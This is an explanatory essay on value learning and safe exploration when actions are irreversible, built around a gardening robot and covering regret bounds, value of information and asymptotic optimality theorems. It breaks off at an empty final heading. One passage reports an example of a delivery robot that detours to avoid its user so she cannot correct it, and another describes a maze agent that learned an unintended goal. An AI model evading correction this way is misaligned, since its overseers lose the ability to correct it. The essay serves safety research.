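# Learning Values When Mistakes Cannot Be Undone: Can an Agent Explore Safely Before It Knows What Is Bad?

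## What does it mean to learn values by acting, and when is an action irreversible?

In artificial intelligence, value learning means inferring from evidence what an agent ought to pursue, instead of having its designers specify the goal in advance. Daniel Dewey proposed the idea in a 2011 paper, *Learning What to Value*. According to the LessWrong entry *value learning*, Dewey's agent starts with many candidate utility functions, which give better outcomes higher scores, and updates the probability of each as it interacts with the world. Soares later named the general challenge the "value learning problem", according to *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). An agent often gets its evidence by acting, so it has to try things before it knows whether trying them does harm, and it cannot undo all of those actions.

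Suppose a gardening robot has a new owner and does not know whether she wants the old hedge along one side of the garden cut down. She may have bought the house because of the hedge, or she may have been meaning to get rid of it for years because it keeps the sun off the kitchen. The robot has a saw and could cut the hedge down by lunchtime, but a hedge that old would not grow back in the owner's lifetime.

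### The garden as a decision problem

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning by trial and error, the robot is called the *agent*. A *state* is a description of the garden at one moment, for example with the hedge standing, the lawn long and the soil dry. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state, such as mowing, watering or sawing. After each action, the garden moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that represents how good the step was. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state, possibly with some randomness.

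A good policy collects a lot of reward over time, which can mean giving some up now. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the total from step $t$ onwards, the *return*, as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks the later rewards. One way to read $\gamma$ is that the whole interaction has a probability of $1-\gamma$ of ending at each step. The choice matters a good deal for a hedge. With $\gamma = 0$ the robot weighs only the present step, and thirty years of the owner looking at stumps count for nothing. With $\gamma$ close enough to 1, those years make up nearly the whole sum.

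### Why ordinary learners try everything

An agent that knows the whole MDP can in principle work out the best policy without trying anything. Usually it knows neither the transition probabilities nor the rewards, so it has to learn them by acting. It then faces a trade-off between *exploitation*, taking the action that looks best on present knowledge, and *exploration*, acting to learn something even though the action looks worse or riskier. The classic example is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with different, unknown payout rates. A player who only exploits may settle on a mediocre machine after one lucky win. To find the best machine, the player has to try each one more than once, because the payouts are random.

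Ordinary algorithms turn this lesson into a rule. The simplest take a random action a small fraction of the time. Others reward the agent for novelty. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes one of these, R-MAX, which plans as if every transition it does not yet know well carried a bonus equal to the largest possible reward. If an R-MAX agent in the garden had mown and watered for a week but never sawn anything, it would rate sawing above its familiar chores and cut down the hedge. It would be working as intended, because its designers built it to try everything in case an untried action turned out to be the best one.

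In a bandit, an action changes what the player earns and learns but leaves the slot machines unchanged, so the player can always return to any of them. The hedge is more like a machine that can be played only once.

### Knowing what the saw does and not knowing whether to use it

Sawing might be risky because the robot cannot predict what will happen (a gap in its transition probabilities) or because it cannot tell whether the outcome is good (a gap in its rewards).

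An agent can know a great deal about how the world works and nothing about what its owner wants. Suppose the robot has a perfect model of gardens. It can predict how long cutting down the hedge will take, where each branch will fall, how much more light will reach the kitchen, and that the stumps will not grow back into anything like the old hedge in the owner's lifetime. It still cannot decide whether to cut, because those predictions don't include what the owner wants. Knowing more botany or having a faster computer would not help. Conversely, a robot whose owner has told it that she loves the hedge may still kill the hedge by pruning it too hard in a dry summer.

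Reinforcement learning can often ignore the difference between learning what an action does and learning whether the result is good, because in its standard model the environment sends a reward signal after each transition. A single trial then gives evidence about both. A robot that saws down a hedge gets no such signal. It sees the same stumps whether the owner wanted more light or loved the hedge, so it learns nothing about her wishes until she comes home, when it is too late to save the hedge.

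Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent already has some values while it is learning others, and that these can affect how willing it is to learn. This is another way in which learning values differs from learning facts. A robot that already pursues sunlight in the kitchen may have a reason to avoid asking about the hedge, whereas a false belief about the soil gives it no reason to avoid a soil test.

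### Where evidence about values comes from

An agent's evidence about values comes mostly from people. It can learn from its owner's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning, which *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces to Russell in 1998 and to Ng and colleagues in 2000, starts from an expert's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. If the owner clips the hedge every June, perhaps she values the hedge. The agent can also learn from comparisons, in which a person looks at several samples of its behaviour and picks the one that best meets the objective, as *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) describes. The owner can also give an instruction ("tidy up along the fence") or provide reward directly by scoring each finished job. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) adds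 that pushing a robot away or turning it off is evidence too. The paper treats all such behaviour as choices, often implicit, that a person makes in light of what she wants.

All of this evidence is ambiguous. The owner may clip the hedge only because the neighbours complain, and "tidy up" does not specify what should happen to it. Inferring values from behaviour requires a model of how people fall short of their own aims, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* observes that earlier models of human error assumed a person's policy stays fixed. That assumption fails for an owner who is still finding out what she likes in a garden. A second problem, according to *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), is that inverse reinforcement learning recovers a person's preferences but not the more basic reward that helped to produce them. The owner may prefer to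 keep the hedge because it blocks road noise, in which case a wall would do as well.

*What is ambitious value learning?*, a post about learning a complete utility function from human behaviour, warns that in practice the system may start using the learned function to choose actions before the estimate has converged. For most chores, this does little harm. A robot that waters garden beds using a half-learned utility function wastes some water, but it can do better next week.

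### Irreversible actions, traps and catastrophes

An *irreversible action* is one after which the agent can no longer return to some earlier situation. We can test for this with Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of safety, which considers how likely some "return policy" would be to bring the agent back to its home state if it were stopped at a given moment. Mowing passes because the grass grows back if the robot waits, but sawing fails. Since the test gives a probability, it also covers in-between cases such as hard pruning, from which a hedge usually but not always recovers.

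Whether an action is irreversible depends on what counts as returning to the same situation. If everything must be exactly as it was, every action is irreversible, because it uses up fuel and time. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, note that an agent in the real world will probably never see exactly the same state twice. Someone therefore has to decide which differences matter. In most gardens, that would mean counting a missing hedge but ignoring a missing blade of grass.

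An irreversible action can be harmless, as composting dead leaves usually is. A *trap* is a set of situations that the agent cannot leave and in which it does worse than it could have done. (*AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of learning agents, uses the word more narrowly, for a state with no way out and very low reward.) The gardens without the old hedge form a set that the robot can enter but never leave, although it can still mow, plant roses or put up a fence there. Whether that set is a trap depends on whether the owner wanted the hedge gone. So a robot with perfect knowledge of effects can work out that sawing down the hedge is irreversible, but not whether it leads into a trap.

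A *catastrophe* is an error that no later good performance can make up for. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which cannot compensate for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. Unlike a trap, a catastrophe depends on the size of the loss. If a robot snaps the tail off a topiary peacock, the garden will be slightly worse permanently, but the robot's good work elsewhere may still leave the owner content. If she grew up with the hedge, however, no amount of lawn care will make up for the damage.

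### Why most guarantees assume that mistakes wash out

In work on exploration, an MDP is called *ergodic* if every state can be reached from every other by some policy. If a garden is ergodic in this sense, an old hedge that has been removed can grow back. The word has a stricter textbook meaning for Markov chains, which involve no choice of action. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) requires that any state of such a chain can lead to any other and that the chain does not get stuck in a cycle.

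Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes something of this kind. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) discusses UCRL2, an algorithm with a performance guarantee for "communicating" MDPs, where again some policy leads from any state to any other. The guarantee depends on the MDP's *diameter* $D$, which is the expected number of steps the quickest policy takes between the two states that are hardest to travel between. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that makes one bad choice needs at most about $D$ steps to get back, so it loses at most about $D$ units of reward. Averaged over $T$ steps of operation, that loss is $D/T$ per step, which shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. The agent can therefore experiment many times and still keep its average loss small, provided that the experiments become rarer with time. But if the agent can cut down even one hedge that never grows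 back, no policy leads back to the earlier state, so $D$ is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies.

Resets also undo an agent's mistakes. In an *episodic* task, each run ends and the next begins from a fresh initial state, so a robot practising in a simulator can cut down the hedge a thousand times. This is an excellent way for the robot to learn what its actions do, but it teaches the robot what the owner wants only if a programmer has already written those wishes into the simulator. Plaut and colleagues raise a different concern about resets, arguing that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet new situations outside the laboratory, however thoroughly it practised inside.

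Moldovan and Abbeel complain that authors treat ergodicity as a harmless technicality when it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. Their example is a robot helicopter that is learning to fly and cannot recover on its own from a crash. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, compare assuming ergodicity with assuming Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. An algorithm designed for Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse when the noise is of another kind, but one designed for an ergodic world may fail catastrophically in a real one, because assuming ergodicity rules out catastrophic failure.

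### Regret, and whom to compare the agent with

*Regret* is the reward an agent loses compared with a reference policy, often the best policy in hindsight. Theorists usually aim for "sublinear" regret, where the total loss grows more slowly than the running time, so the average loss per step goes to zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists sublinear regret as impossible in general environments but possible where the agent can recover from its mistakes. People who assume recoverability therefore have a reason to do so, and proofs about traps support that reason.

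The definition doesn't specify which garden the reference policy starts from. The robot and the reference policy can start on the same day in identical gardens, each looking after its own. Cutting down a beloved hedge then counts against the robot on every later day. Alternatively, the reference policy can start from whatever garden the robot has made, and regret measures how much better it would do from there. Once the hedge is gone, even the best policy can only mow, plant and water, so a robot that has learned to do those things well has no regret. Plaut and colleagues group this more forgiving comparison with the assumptions that make every error recoverable. Cohen and colleagues note that, oddly, it counts an agent in a trap as acting optimally.

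Plaut and colleagues start the agent and its reference from the same state. Their reference is a *mentor* (some papers say "advisor"), a person or trusted policy that the agent can ask to choose or demonstrate an action. The mentor need not be optimal. In the garden, it might be the previous owners' gardener. When the robot asks him what to do with the hedge, he picks up the shears rather than the saw. The robot can copy him, so it learns what to do without felling anything. But it still has to judge which experiments it may make without asking, and a regress begins because that judgement also requires values.

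## Why does judging exploration lead to a regress?

When the gardener is away, the robot must judge for itself which experiments are too dangerous. The difficulty is easiest to see as a list of premises.

1. Before an agent makes a trial, it must weigh how bad the result could be.
2. How bad a result is depends on values that the agent has not yet learned.
3. To learn those values it needs evidence, which it gets by making another trial or by asking someone.
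4. That trial or question is an action too, and its result could also be bad.

Premise 4 gives the agent a new action to judge, so premise 1 applies again. To make its first trial responsibly, the agent would need the results of an earlier trial, and to make that one responsibly, it would need the results of a still earlier one, and so on.

Some careless learners, such as an R-MAX agent, escape the argument by ignoring premise 1 and starting to saw. Another agent might try to avoid premise 3 by watching its owner, but if she clips the hedge once a year, it could wait eleven months for its first evidence. Whether the kitchen can stay dark that long again depends on what she values. Premise 2 is the easiest to deny because a designer can supply some values in advance, but the designer then has to decide which ones.

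Lee-Sursin and Ryoo (2026), in *A Regress Argument Concerning Autonomous Self-Correction in AI Agents*, find a similar regress in "self-healing" agents, which detect and correct their own failures without outside help. Such an agent has to assess its own performance, but its assessments can be wrong, so it must assess those too, and so on up a hierarchy that no finite system can complete. The robot in the garden has a worse problem because it doesn't yet have the benchmark that a self-healing agent has but may apply badly.

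### The hedge in numbers

Suppose the robot believes with probability 0.9 that the owner wants the hedge cut down. Cutting it is worth +10 if she does and −100 if she doesn't. Leaving it is worth 0 either way. The robot can also phone her first, which subtracts 1 from the value of the outcome, and then do as she says.

| | She wants it cut (0.9) | She wants to keep it (0.1) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
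| Cut now | +10 | −100 | −1 |
| Leave it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then obey | +9 | −1 | 8 |

Cutting straight away is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, slightly worse than doing nothing. If the robot phones first, it gains 10 nine times out of ten, never cuts against her wishes, and loses 1 for the call. That is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, so the robot should phone first.

The robot is supposed to be finding out what the owner values, but the figure of 100 already contains part of the answer. If $L$ is the loss from an unwanted cut, cutting is worth $9 - 0.1L$ on average, which is better than leaving the hedge only if $L$ is below 90. A robot can have the 90% probability exactly right and still not know whether $L$ is below 90. For an owner who wouldn't much mind and would put up a trellis, $L$ might be 20, and cutting would gain 7. If her late father planted the hedge, $L$ might be 1,000, and cutting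 would lose 91.

A fixed rule such as "cut only when at least 95% sure" does not avoid this, because the right threshold depends on $L$. Cutting beats leaving when the probability that she wants the cut exceeds $L/(L+10)$, which is 67% for an $L$ of 20, 91% for 100 and 99% for 1,000. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a decision framework for assistants that offer help unprompted, makes the same point more generally. A fixed threshold on the probability that a user needs something may be the wrong rule unless the benefit of acting rises with that probability and the action's other attributes are either fixed or averaged over correctly.

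Asking looks more promising, because its value of 8 in the table does not depend on $L$. A robot that phones and obeys does not need to know how much she loves the hedge, as long as it never misunderstands her. Suppose that when she says no, it hears yes one time in twenty. It will then cut down a treasured hedge with probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and asking is worth $8 - 0.005L$. If $L$ is 100, that is still 7.5, but if $L$ is above 1,600, asking is worse than leaving the hedge alone.

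### What a question costs

Setting the penalty for a phone call at 1 is also a value judgement. The owner may be glad that the robot checked, or she may be at a funeral. The robot has yet to learn how much an interruption matters to her compared with a hedge, and it would have to interrupt her to ask whether she minds being interrupted. Some questions also do harm that can't be undone. If she is having the hedge removed as a surprise for her husband, a robot that checks with him spoils the surprise.

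Formal models usually settle the matter by stipulation. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) has an assistant compare asking with acting, and subtracts one cost for the question and another for the user's answer, both of which it takes as given. In an example from *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), an agent has to find out from its mother or its father which of two careers it should pursue, and walking over to either parent takes time. Each turn costs 0.1 under both of the candidate reward functions, so the agent can weigh the walk without knowing which career is correct. (It can also choose which parent to ask, and so steer what it learns.)

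That is convenient, but in a real garden the burden of a call would probably differ between the candidates. An owner who loves her garden may enjoy questions about it, whereas one who bought a robot so she could stop thinking about it may not. The robot's estimate of that burden would then depend on what it is calling to find out.

### The value of information

Decision theory has a standard method for deciding whether to find something out before acting. The *value of information* is how much better an agent expects to decide after learning something than before. *Value of Information* (2026), which applies the idea to agents that talk with people and credits it to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), uses it to choose questions. In symbols, the value of a question $q$ is

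$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \mathbb{E}_y\left[\max_a \mathrm{EU}(a \mid b_y)\right] - \max_a \mathrm{EU}(a \mid b)$$

where $b$ is the agent's present belief about what the person wants, $y$ is a possible answer, $b_y$ is the belief after that answer, and EU is the expected utility of an action $a$. The agent subtracts the cost of asking, picks the question with the highest positive net value, and acts at once if no question has one. In the garden, the best action after an answer is worth 9 on average and the best action now is worth 0, so the answer is worth 9 and the call is worth 8.

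Before costs, information about values is never worth less than nothing. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves this by comparing an agent that knows the true reward function with one that has to act on the average of the candidates:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_R\left[V_R^\pi\right] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_R\left[\max_\pi V_R^\pi\right]$$

$V_R^\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under reward function $R$. The agent picks one policy for all the candidate reward functions on the left side, and the best policy for each on the right. The right side cannot be smaller, because an informed agent could always use the policy it would have picked without the information.

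Information can still be worth nothing. *Proactive Service Agents* observes that an answer cannot have positive value if it does not change the agent's beliefs, its permissions, or the value of its later actions. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies agents that incur a penalty for observing rewards. It includes a case where the agent will pass through certain states whatever it does, so it should not accept a penalty to learn how good those states are.

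To apply any of this to values, the robot must treat what the owner wants as an unknown fact and her answers as evidence about it. Arbital, an explanatory website, describes a simpler delivery robot that does not do this. It is 60% confident that its user wants an item brought to her home and 40% confident that she wants it at her office. It maximises only the reward function that best explains its observations so far, so it heads for her home. One route passes the restaurant where she is having lunch, and she could correct the robot if she saw it going the wrong way. The robot will go well out of its way to avoid her, because under that reward function home is the right place and a correction could only make the delivery worse.

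The article offers two repairs. The first, which follows Dewey, is to fix a joint probability distribution over everything the robot might observe and every utility function the user might have. The robot's goal is then the expected utility given all its interactions, including future ones. What the user says at lunch becomes evidence about a fixed goal, so the robot has a reason to go past the restaurant. The second repair is for the robot to learn what the user thinks of its methods. Few people would approve of a robot that hides from them, so the robot could learn not to hide. But it would have to learn this before lunch, so the regress only moves back a step.

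### Who judges the prior?

Dewey's approach answers part of the argument by giving the robot a *prior*, the probabilities it assigns before it has any evidence. The robot has not learned the owner's values, but it can average over what they might be and compute an expected loss for every action, including phone calls, without needing an earlier trial.

The robot's next action then depends heavily on its prior, especially the parts that experience is slow to correct. Suppose the robot thinks $L$ is 50 for most owners but 10,000 for one in a hundred. The average is 149.5, and cutting without asking is worth about −6. If it instead thinks $L$ is 10,000 for only one owner in a thousand, the average falls to about 60, and cutting is worth about +3. So the choice between cutting and leaving depends on whether the robot thinks one owner in a hundred or one in a thousand would be devastated. It could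 not estimate that proportion from its own trials without devastating several people.

A prior can also make the agent stop looking for evidence. If the robot starts out 99.9% sure that the owner wants the hedge gone, then with the original figures ($L = 100$), cutting at once is worth 9.89 and an answer from her would add only 0.1. A phone call that subtracts 1 therefore looks like a waste. The proof that information never has negative value still holds, but it uses the agent's own probabilities, and from those an overconfident agent will correctly calculate that it has almost nothing to learn.

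In an online exchange about safe exploration, the AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah disagreed about how much a prior settles. Hubinger was worried about agents that explore only because it helps them pursue the goal they already have. In his example, a model that should go to the end of a maze has instead learned to look for a green arrow. Exploring makes it better at getting around larger mazes, but it has no reason to try both the arrow and the end of the maze to find out which its designers meant. Hubinger called exploring to find out the intended goal "objective exploration" and asked how to do it properly.

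Shah replied that an agent uncertain about objectives would explore them, and that it should do so as it explores anything else, according to the value of information. He added that this requires somebody to specify a good probability distribution over objectives. Without one, there is no proper way to explore objectives, just as there is no proper way to explore a maze without a prior over where untried turnings might lead. Shah thought an agent with the right uncertainty should act optimally on it, and that further limits on exploration were necessary only if the agent could not do the calculation properly. Hubinger accepted most of this but still saw no obvious way to build such an agent or to check that the attempt had succeeded. It was also unclear to him what the right distribution over objectives should be or how to learn it.

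Shah seems right that a good prior would be enough, at least for an agent that can do the calculations. But the regress is about where that prior comes from. If the agent has to learn the prior, it needs evidence from trials, which it has to judge by some earlier prior. If designers write the prior in, they have given the agent some values after all.

### Is the regress vicious?

Only some endless series are a problem for a theory. *Infinite Regress Arguments*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of the natural numbers, which never run out because each has a successor. Few people find this worrying. But if every event is caused by an earlier event, the series of events goes back without end, which is a problem if time began with the Big Bang. The robot's trials raise the same kind of problem, because each trial needs an earlier one and the robot has been running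 for only a limited time.

The encyclopedia also describes Anne, who borrows a bag of sugar from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on forever. Everyone can say where their bag came from, but nobody in the chain ever supplied any sugar. A robot that based every judgement of harm on an earlier judgement would have the same problem, because it couldn't explain how information about the owner's wishes entered the chain. The philosopher Ricki Bliss argues that such a chain can be harmless if we only want an explanation of each member. That defence doesn't help a robot much, because its chain of judgements has to start somewhere.

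However, premise 1 requires less than it first appears to. The robot has to weigh how bad a phone call could be, but it doesn't need the exact figure. With the numbers in the table, phoning beats both alternatives as long as the harm from the call is below 9. A robot that knows only that a short call rarely bothers anyone that much can make the call and learn from the owner's reaction how readily to call next time. Lee-Sursin and Ryoo include a pragmatic reply of this sort, which tolerates imperfect self-healing, among the possible ways to stop their regress, but they add that every way has a drawback. In the garden, the drawback is that the robot must already know the harm is below 9.

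So the regress is vicious for an agent that starts with no values, since it cannot put any limit on how bad a phone call might be. It is much less serious for an agent that starts with a few rough values, as long as they are roughly right about the worst cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers who reject bottomless chains of dependence generally accept a chain that has a first member and builds on it forever. In the same way, an agent that starts with some values can keep learning about its owner for as long as it runs.

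### Where the regress could end

Philosophers usually stop a regress of justification either with foundations, which need no further support, or with a set of beliefs that support one another. A few accept the endless chain, but a robot that must decide in a limited time can't. A machine could also have someone else do the judging.

A designer can stop the regress by giving the agent an *unlearned default*, which it acts on without first having to justify it. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, an agent that has asked neither parent treats the two careers as equally likely to be right. Other defaults limit an ignorant agent to actions it can undo, or make it plan for the worst case it finds credible. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) favours a less restrictive default, under which the agent carries out plans with large effects but pauses to get more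 information about the reward when it would otherwise destroy *option value*, its ability to pursue other goals later. Leaving the hedge scored 0 in the table, but the true value of leaving it is higher because the agent can still take it down tomorrow, after the owner has been home.

A default works from the first day and requires no questions, but it relies on a designer's guess about what matters. A robot that never removes anything permanently will also leave a rotten tree leaning over the nursery. And designers can disagree about the default, which gives them a regress of their own. Robinson (2025), in *The AI-design regress*, considers AI systems that make moral decisions affecting people who disagree about which decisions are right and which methods would produce them. Designers ought to avoid arbitrary choices, but settling one disagreement without being arbitrary raises another about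 how to settle it. Philosophers face a similar problem when they ask how people should act if they are unsure which moral principles are true, and then unsure which principles to use for handling that uncertainty. Robinson argues that existing proposals for where to stop are either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement, and offers designers a new strategy. Designers at least have an advantage over the robot because they have lived among people and have some idea of what upsets them.

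With an *outside judge*, the agent does not need to know how bad it is to fell a hedge, because someone who does know decides whether to fell it. The judge may be the owner, a mentor, or a person who evaluates descriptions of the agent's possible actions before it takes any of them. Designers already play this part in much of reinforcement learning. As Shah pointed out to Hubinger, an algorithm that people wrote, rather than the agent, often decides where the agent explores during training. For self-healing agents, Lee-Sursin and Ryoo also consider using feedback from the environment as the external standard. A robot could learn from such feedback whether its saw is blunt, but not whether the owner wanted the hedge. The judge of values therefore has to be a person, or something that already reflects what a person wants. The agent must still recognise when to consult the judge, and the judge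 must recognise the danger.

The remaining possibility is *mutual support*. The robot might believe that the owner values the hedge because she clips it every June, that people tend to look after what they value, and that they rarely resent being asked about something permanent. None of these beliefs is a foundation, and the robot could revise any of them in light of the others. In a more ambitious version, the agent would learn at every level at once, including how to interpret feedback. Mutual support suits an agent whose starting values are partly wrong, because any single mistake can be corrected. But beliefs can agree with one another and still be false. A robot that has only worked for people clearing overgrown gardens could consistently believe that nobody minds losing a hedge, and its beliefs would give it no reason to phone the owner.

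## What happens to an agent that explores without help?

An agent without help can learn only from its own trials. Plaut and colleagues use a small problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show how little those trials can guarantee. An agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot undo either choice. Nothing it has seen so far indicates which action is which.

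Suppose Heaven pays 1 per step, Hell pays 0, and the agent runs for $T$ steps, spending the first of them on the choice. A wrong choice then costs it $T-1$ compared with a right one. Now imagine two worlds that are mirror images of each other. Action 1 leads to Heaven in world A and to Hell in world B. The agent has the same information in both worlds, so whatever rule it uses, it picks action 1 with the same probability $p$ in both. Its expected regret is

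$$(1-p)(T-1) \ \text{ in world A} \qquad \text{and} \qquad p\,(T-1) \ \text{ in world B.}$$

The two losses add up to $T-1$, so at least one of them is $(T-1)/2$ or more. An agent that always picks action 1 does perfectly in world A and loses everything in world B. Tossing a coin evens out the two losses without reducing their sum. The larger loss grows in proportion to $T$ under any rule, so no agent can have sublinear regret in both worlds.

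*Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) describes the same problem. It gives a minimum expected regret of $T/2$ when both worlds are equally likely, because it counts the first step too. It adds that knowing everything about the problem except which action is good would not help the agent. The robot with a perfect model of gardens is in that position, because it does not know which garden the owner would call Heaven.

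An agent cannot get the guarantee by waiting either. Suppose a third action let it stay where it was for a reward of 1/2 per step. In both worlds, an agent that waited forever would earn 1/2 less per step than in Heaven. This is about as much as the agent that tosses a coin loses on average, though the waiting agent never ends up in Hell.

Osband and Van Roy list several conditions under which sublinear regret is possible, but the garden does not meet even the weakest one. That condition allows states that the agent can never return to, but only if every policy eventually leaves them. The garden fails it because a robot that never picks up the saw can keep the hedge indefinitely.

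### Doing as well as possible from here

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, set a weaker standard for an agent that starts with no knowledge and learns any task, from playing chess to mowing the lawn. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every world of some large class, it eventually does as well as is possible from wherever it has ended up. Cohen and colleagues use the class of all *computable* environments, in which a program could calculate the probability of each next observation and reward from the history so far. These environments can contain traps, and their rules can change over time.

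The definition comes in two strengths. Let $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ be the value of policy $\pi$ in world $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$, which is everything the agent has done and seen before step $t$. This value is a discounted average of future rewards, so it lies between 0 and 1 if the rewards do. Let $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ be the best value that any policy could achieve from the same point. An agent is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if, in every world $\nu$ of the class,

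$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

An agent is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time goes to 0. Suppose two slot machines pay out two-thirds and one-third of the time. A strongly optimal agent's probability of choosing the worse machine must go to 0. For a weakly optimal agent, only the fraction of turns spent on that machine must go to 0, so it can make infinitely many bad mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

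Both values in the gap start from the agent's own history, so this is the forgiving comparison, which counts an agent in a trap as optimal. In Hell, $V^*$ is also 0, so there is no gap. An agent that gets trapped in its first minute can therefore pass the test. Lattimore and Hutter thought this was unavoidable when learning in worlds with traps.

Lattimore and Hutter's proofs suggest that a cautious agent would not easily achieve asymptotic optimality. They showed that no deterministic agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal, even if every world in the class is deterministic. In their argument, an action called "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives nothing, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop taking long runs of "down". But then it cannot discover that it is in a world where one more long run of "down" would have led to a reward of 1 forever.

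A randomised agent can get round this by making long runs less and less likely without ruling them out. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents one called Inq, which is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more from it. Inq meets the strong standard if it discounts future rewards geometrically, as in the formula for the return, or in a similar way.

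### Why it has to try everything

The following year, Cohen and colleagues worked out what an agent must do to meet either standard. Their one assumption about the true world, which they call *No Heaven*, is that no course of action has a value that approaches 1. In the garden, the weeds always come back. The robot may have infinitely many perfect days, but it never reaches a point after which nearly every day is perfect. The agent does not know that the assumption holds.

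The *Try Everything lemma* follows from this. It applies to any situation that keeps recurring and that a program could recognise from the agent's history, such as "the roses are in bloom and there is bleach in the shed". For any computable course of action and any number of steps, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, infinitely often start from that situation and follow that course of action for that many steps.

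The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robot has poured bleach on the roses twice, with dismal results, and never does it again, although it has the chance every summer. Consider a second world that matches the true one until the robot bleaches the roses a third time. From then on, the robot receives a reward of 1 at every step. This world is absurd, but it is computable, so it belongs to the class.

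The robot never bleaches the roses a third time, so it sees the same things and earns the same rewards in both worlds. Because of the No Heaven assumption, the value of its policy eventually stays below some ceiling, say 0.8. In the second world, though, the best policy whenever the roses are in bloom is to fetch the bleach, which is worth 1. The gap is therefore at least 0.2 every summer, so the robot cannot be strongly asymptotically optimal in the second world unless it bleaches the roses a third time. The same argument applies to a fourth time and a fifth, and Cohen and colleagues extend it to longer courses of action one step at a time.

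*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* had already pointed out that an asymptotically optimal agent has to look into every trap in case it contains treasure. A co-author of the 2020 paper had met the same problem as a child, when he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, as an asymptotically optimal agent would have had to, but it bothered him that he might be missing out for the rest of his life.

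### Everything happens or becomes impossible

The hedge differs from the roses because the robot can cut it down only once. But if the hedge, the saw and a working robot all remained available forever, then by the lemma the robot would have to use the saw, so they cannot all last forever.

Cohen and colleagues turn this into a theorem about any event. They call an event accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed $k$-step course of action would cause the event with probability above some positive $\varepsilon$. Otherwise the event "becomes inaccessible". They prove that, for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent in a world without Heaven, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1.

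The proof is short. If the event stays accessible, the agent will make infinitely many attempts at the course of action that could cause it. Each attempt fails with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$, so $N$ attempts all fail with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the chance that 500 attempts all fail is below 0.7%, and it goes to zero as the attempts continue. A slightly milder result holds for weakly optimal agents: an event that never happens must stop being *regularly* accessible, meaning accessible at a positive long-run frequency.

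The paper's title comes from applying the theorem to the event "the agent gets destroyed". Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that nothing the agent does affects what it observes or earns. A sceptical reader could define it as the set of histories about which that reader would agree, if asked, that something had destroyed the agent. The theorem holds under any of these definitions. "Incapacitated" means that destruction has become inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues defend the word by noting that mental hospitals worry about pens, because even a pen gives people the capacity to destroy themselves. An advanced agent with no way left to come to harm has probably lost most of its other abilities too.

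The word is still stronger than what the theorem proves. If the owner locks up the saw for good, felling the hedge becomes inaccessible, but the robot can do everything else as before. In a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah thought we should expect the agent to be destroyed eventually, because its destruction is so unlikely to become physically impossible. That seems right for a machine that moves about in the open, but less obviously right for one in a sealed laboratory.

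The theorem also applies to events other than harm to the robot, and an owner may worry about those more. For example, a robot could bring down the hedge or cause the neighbour's dog to drink weedkiller without damaging itself.

The theorem's "with probability 1" describes an endless run, so a robot that its owner scraps after ten years might never try the saw. Lattimore and Hutter admit that in practice people usually care about more immediate behaviour. But an agent can come to harm early. Cohen and colleagues ran several agents in a simulated grid of 10 by 10 cells, where each cell had a one-in-five chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 per step forever. Inq, BayesExp and a Thompson sampling agent each explored until they fell into a trap. BayesExp seeks out whatever it expects to learn most from, while a Thompson sampling agent draws a hypothesis at random from its beliefs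 and acts for a while as if it were true. Mentee, the paper's own agent, leaves exploration to a mentor and did better. Traps are rarely that common in real gardens, but a robot that explores everywhere will usually find one even if there are few.

### The agent that stops exploring

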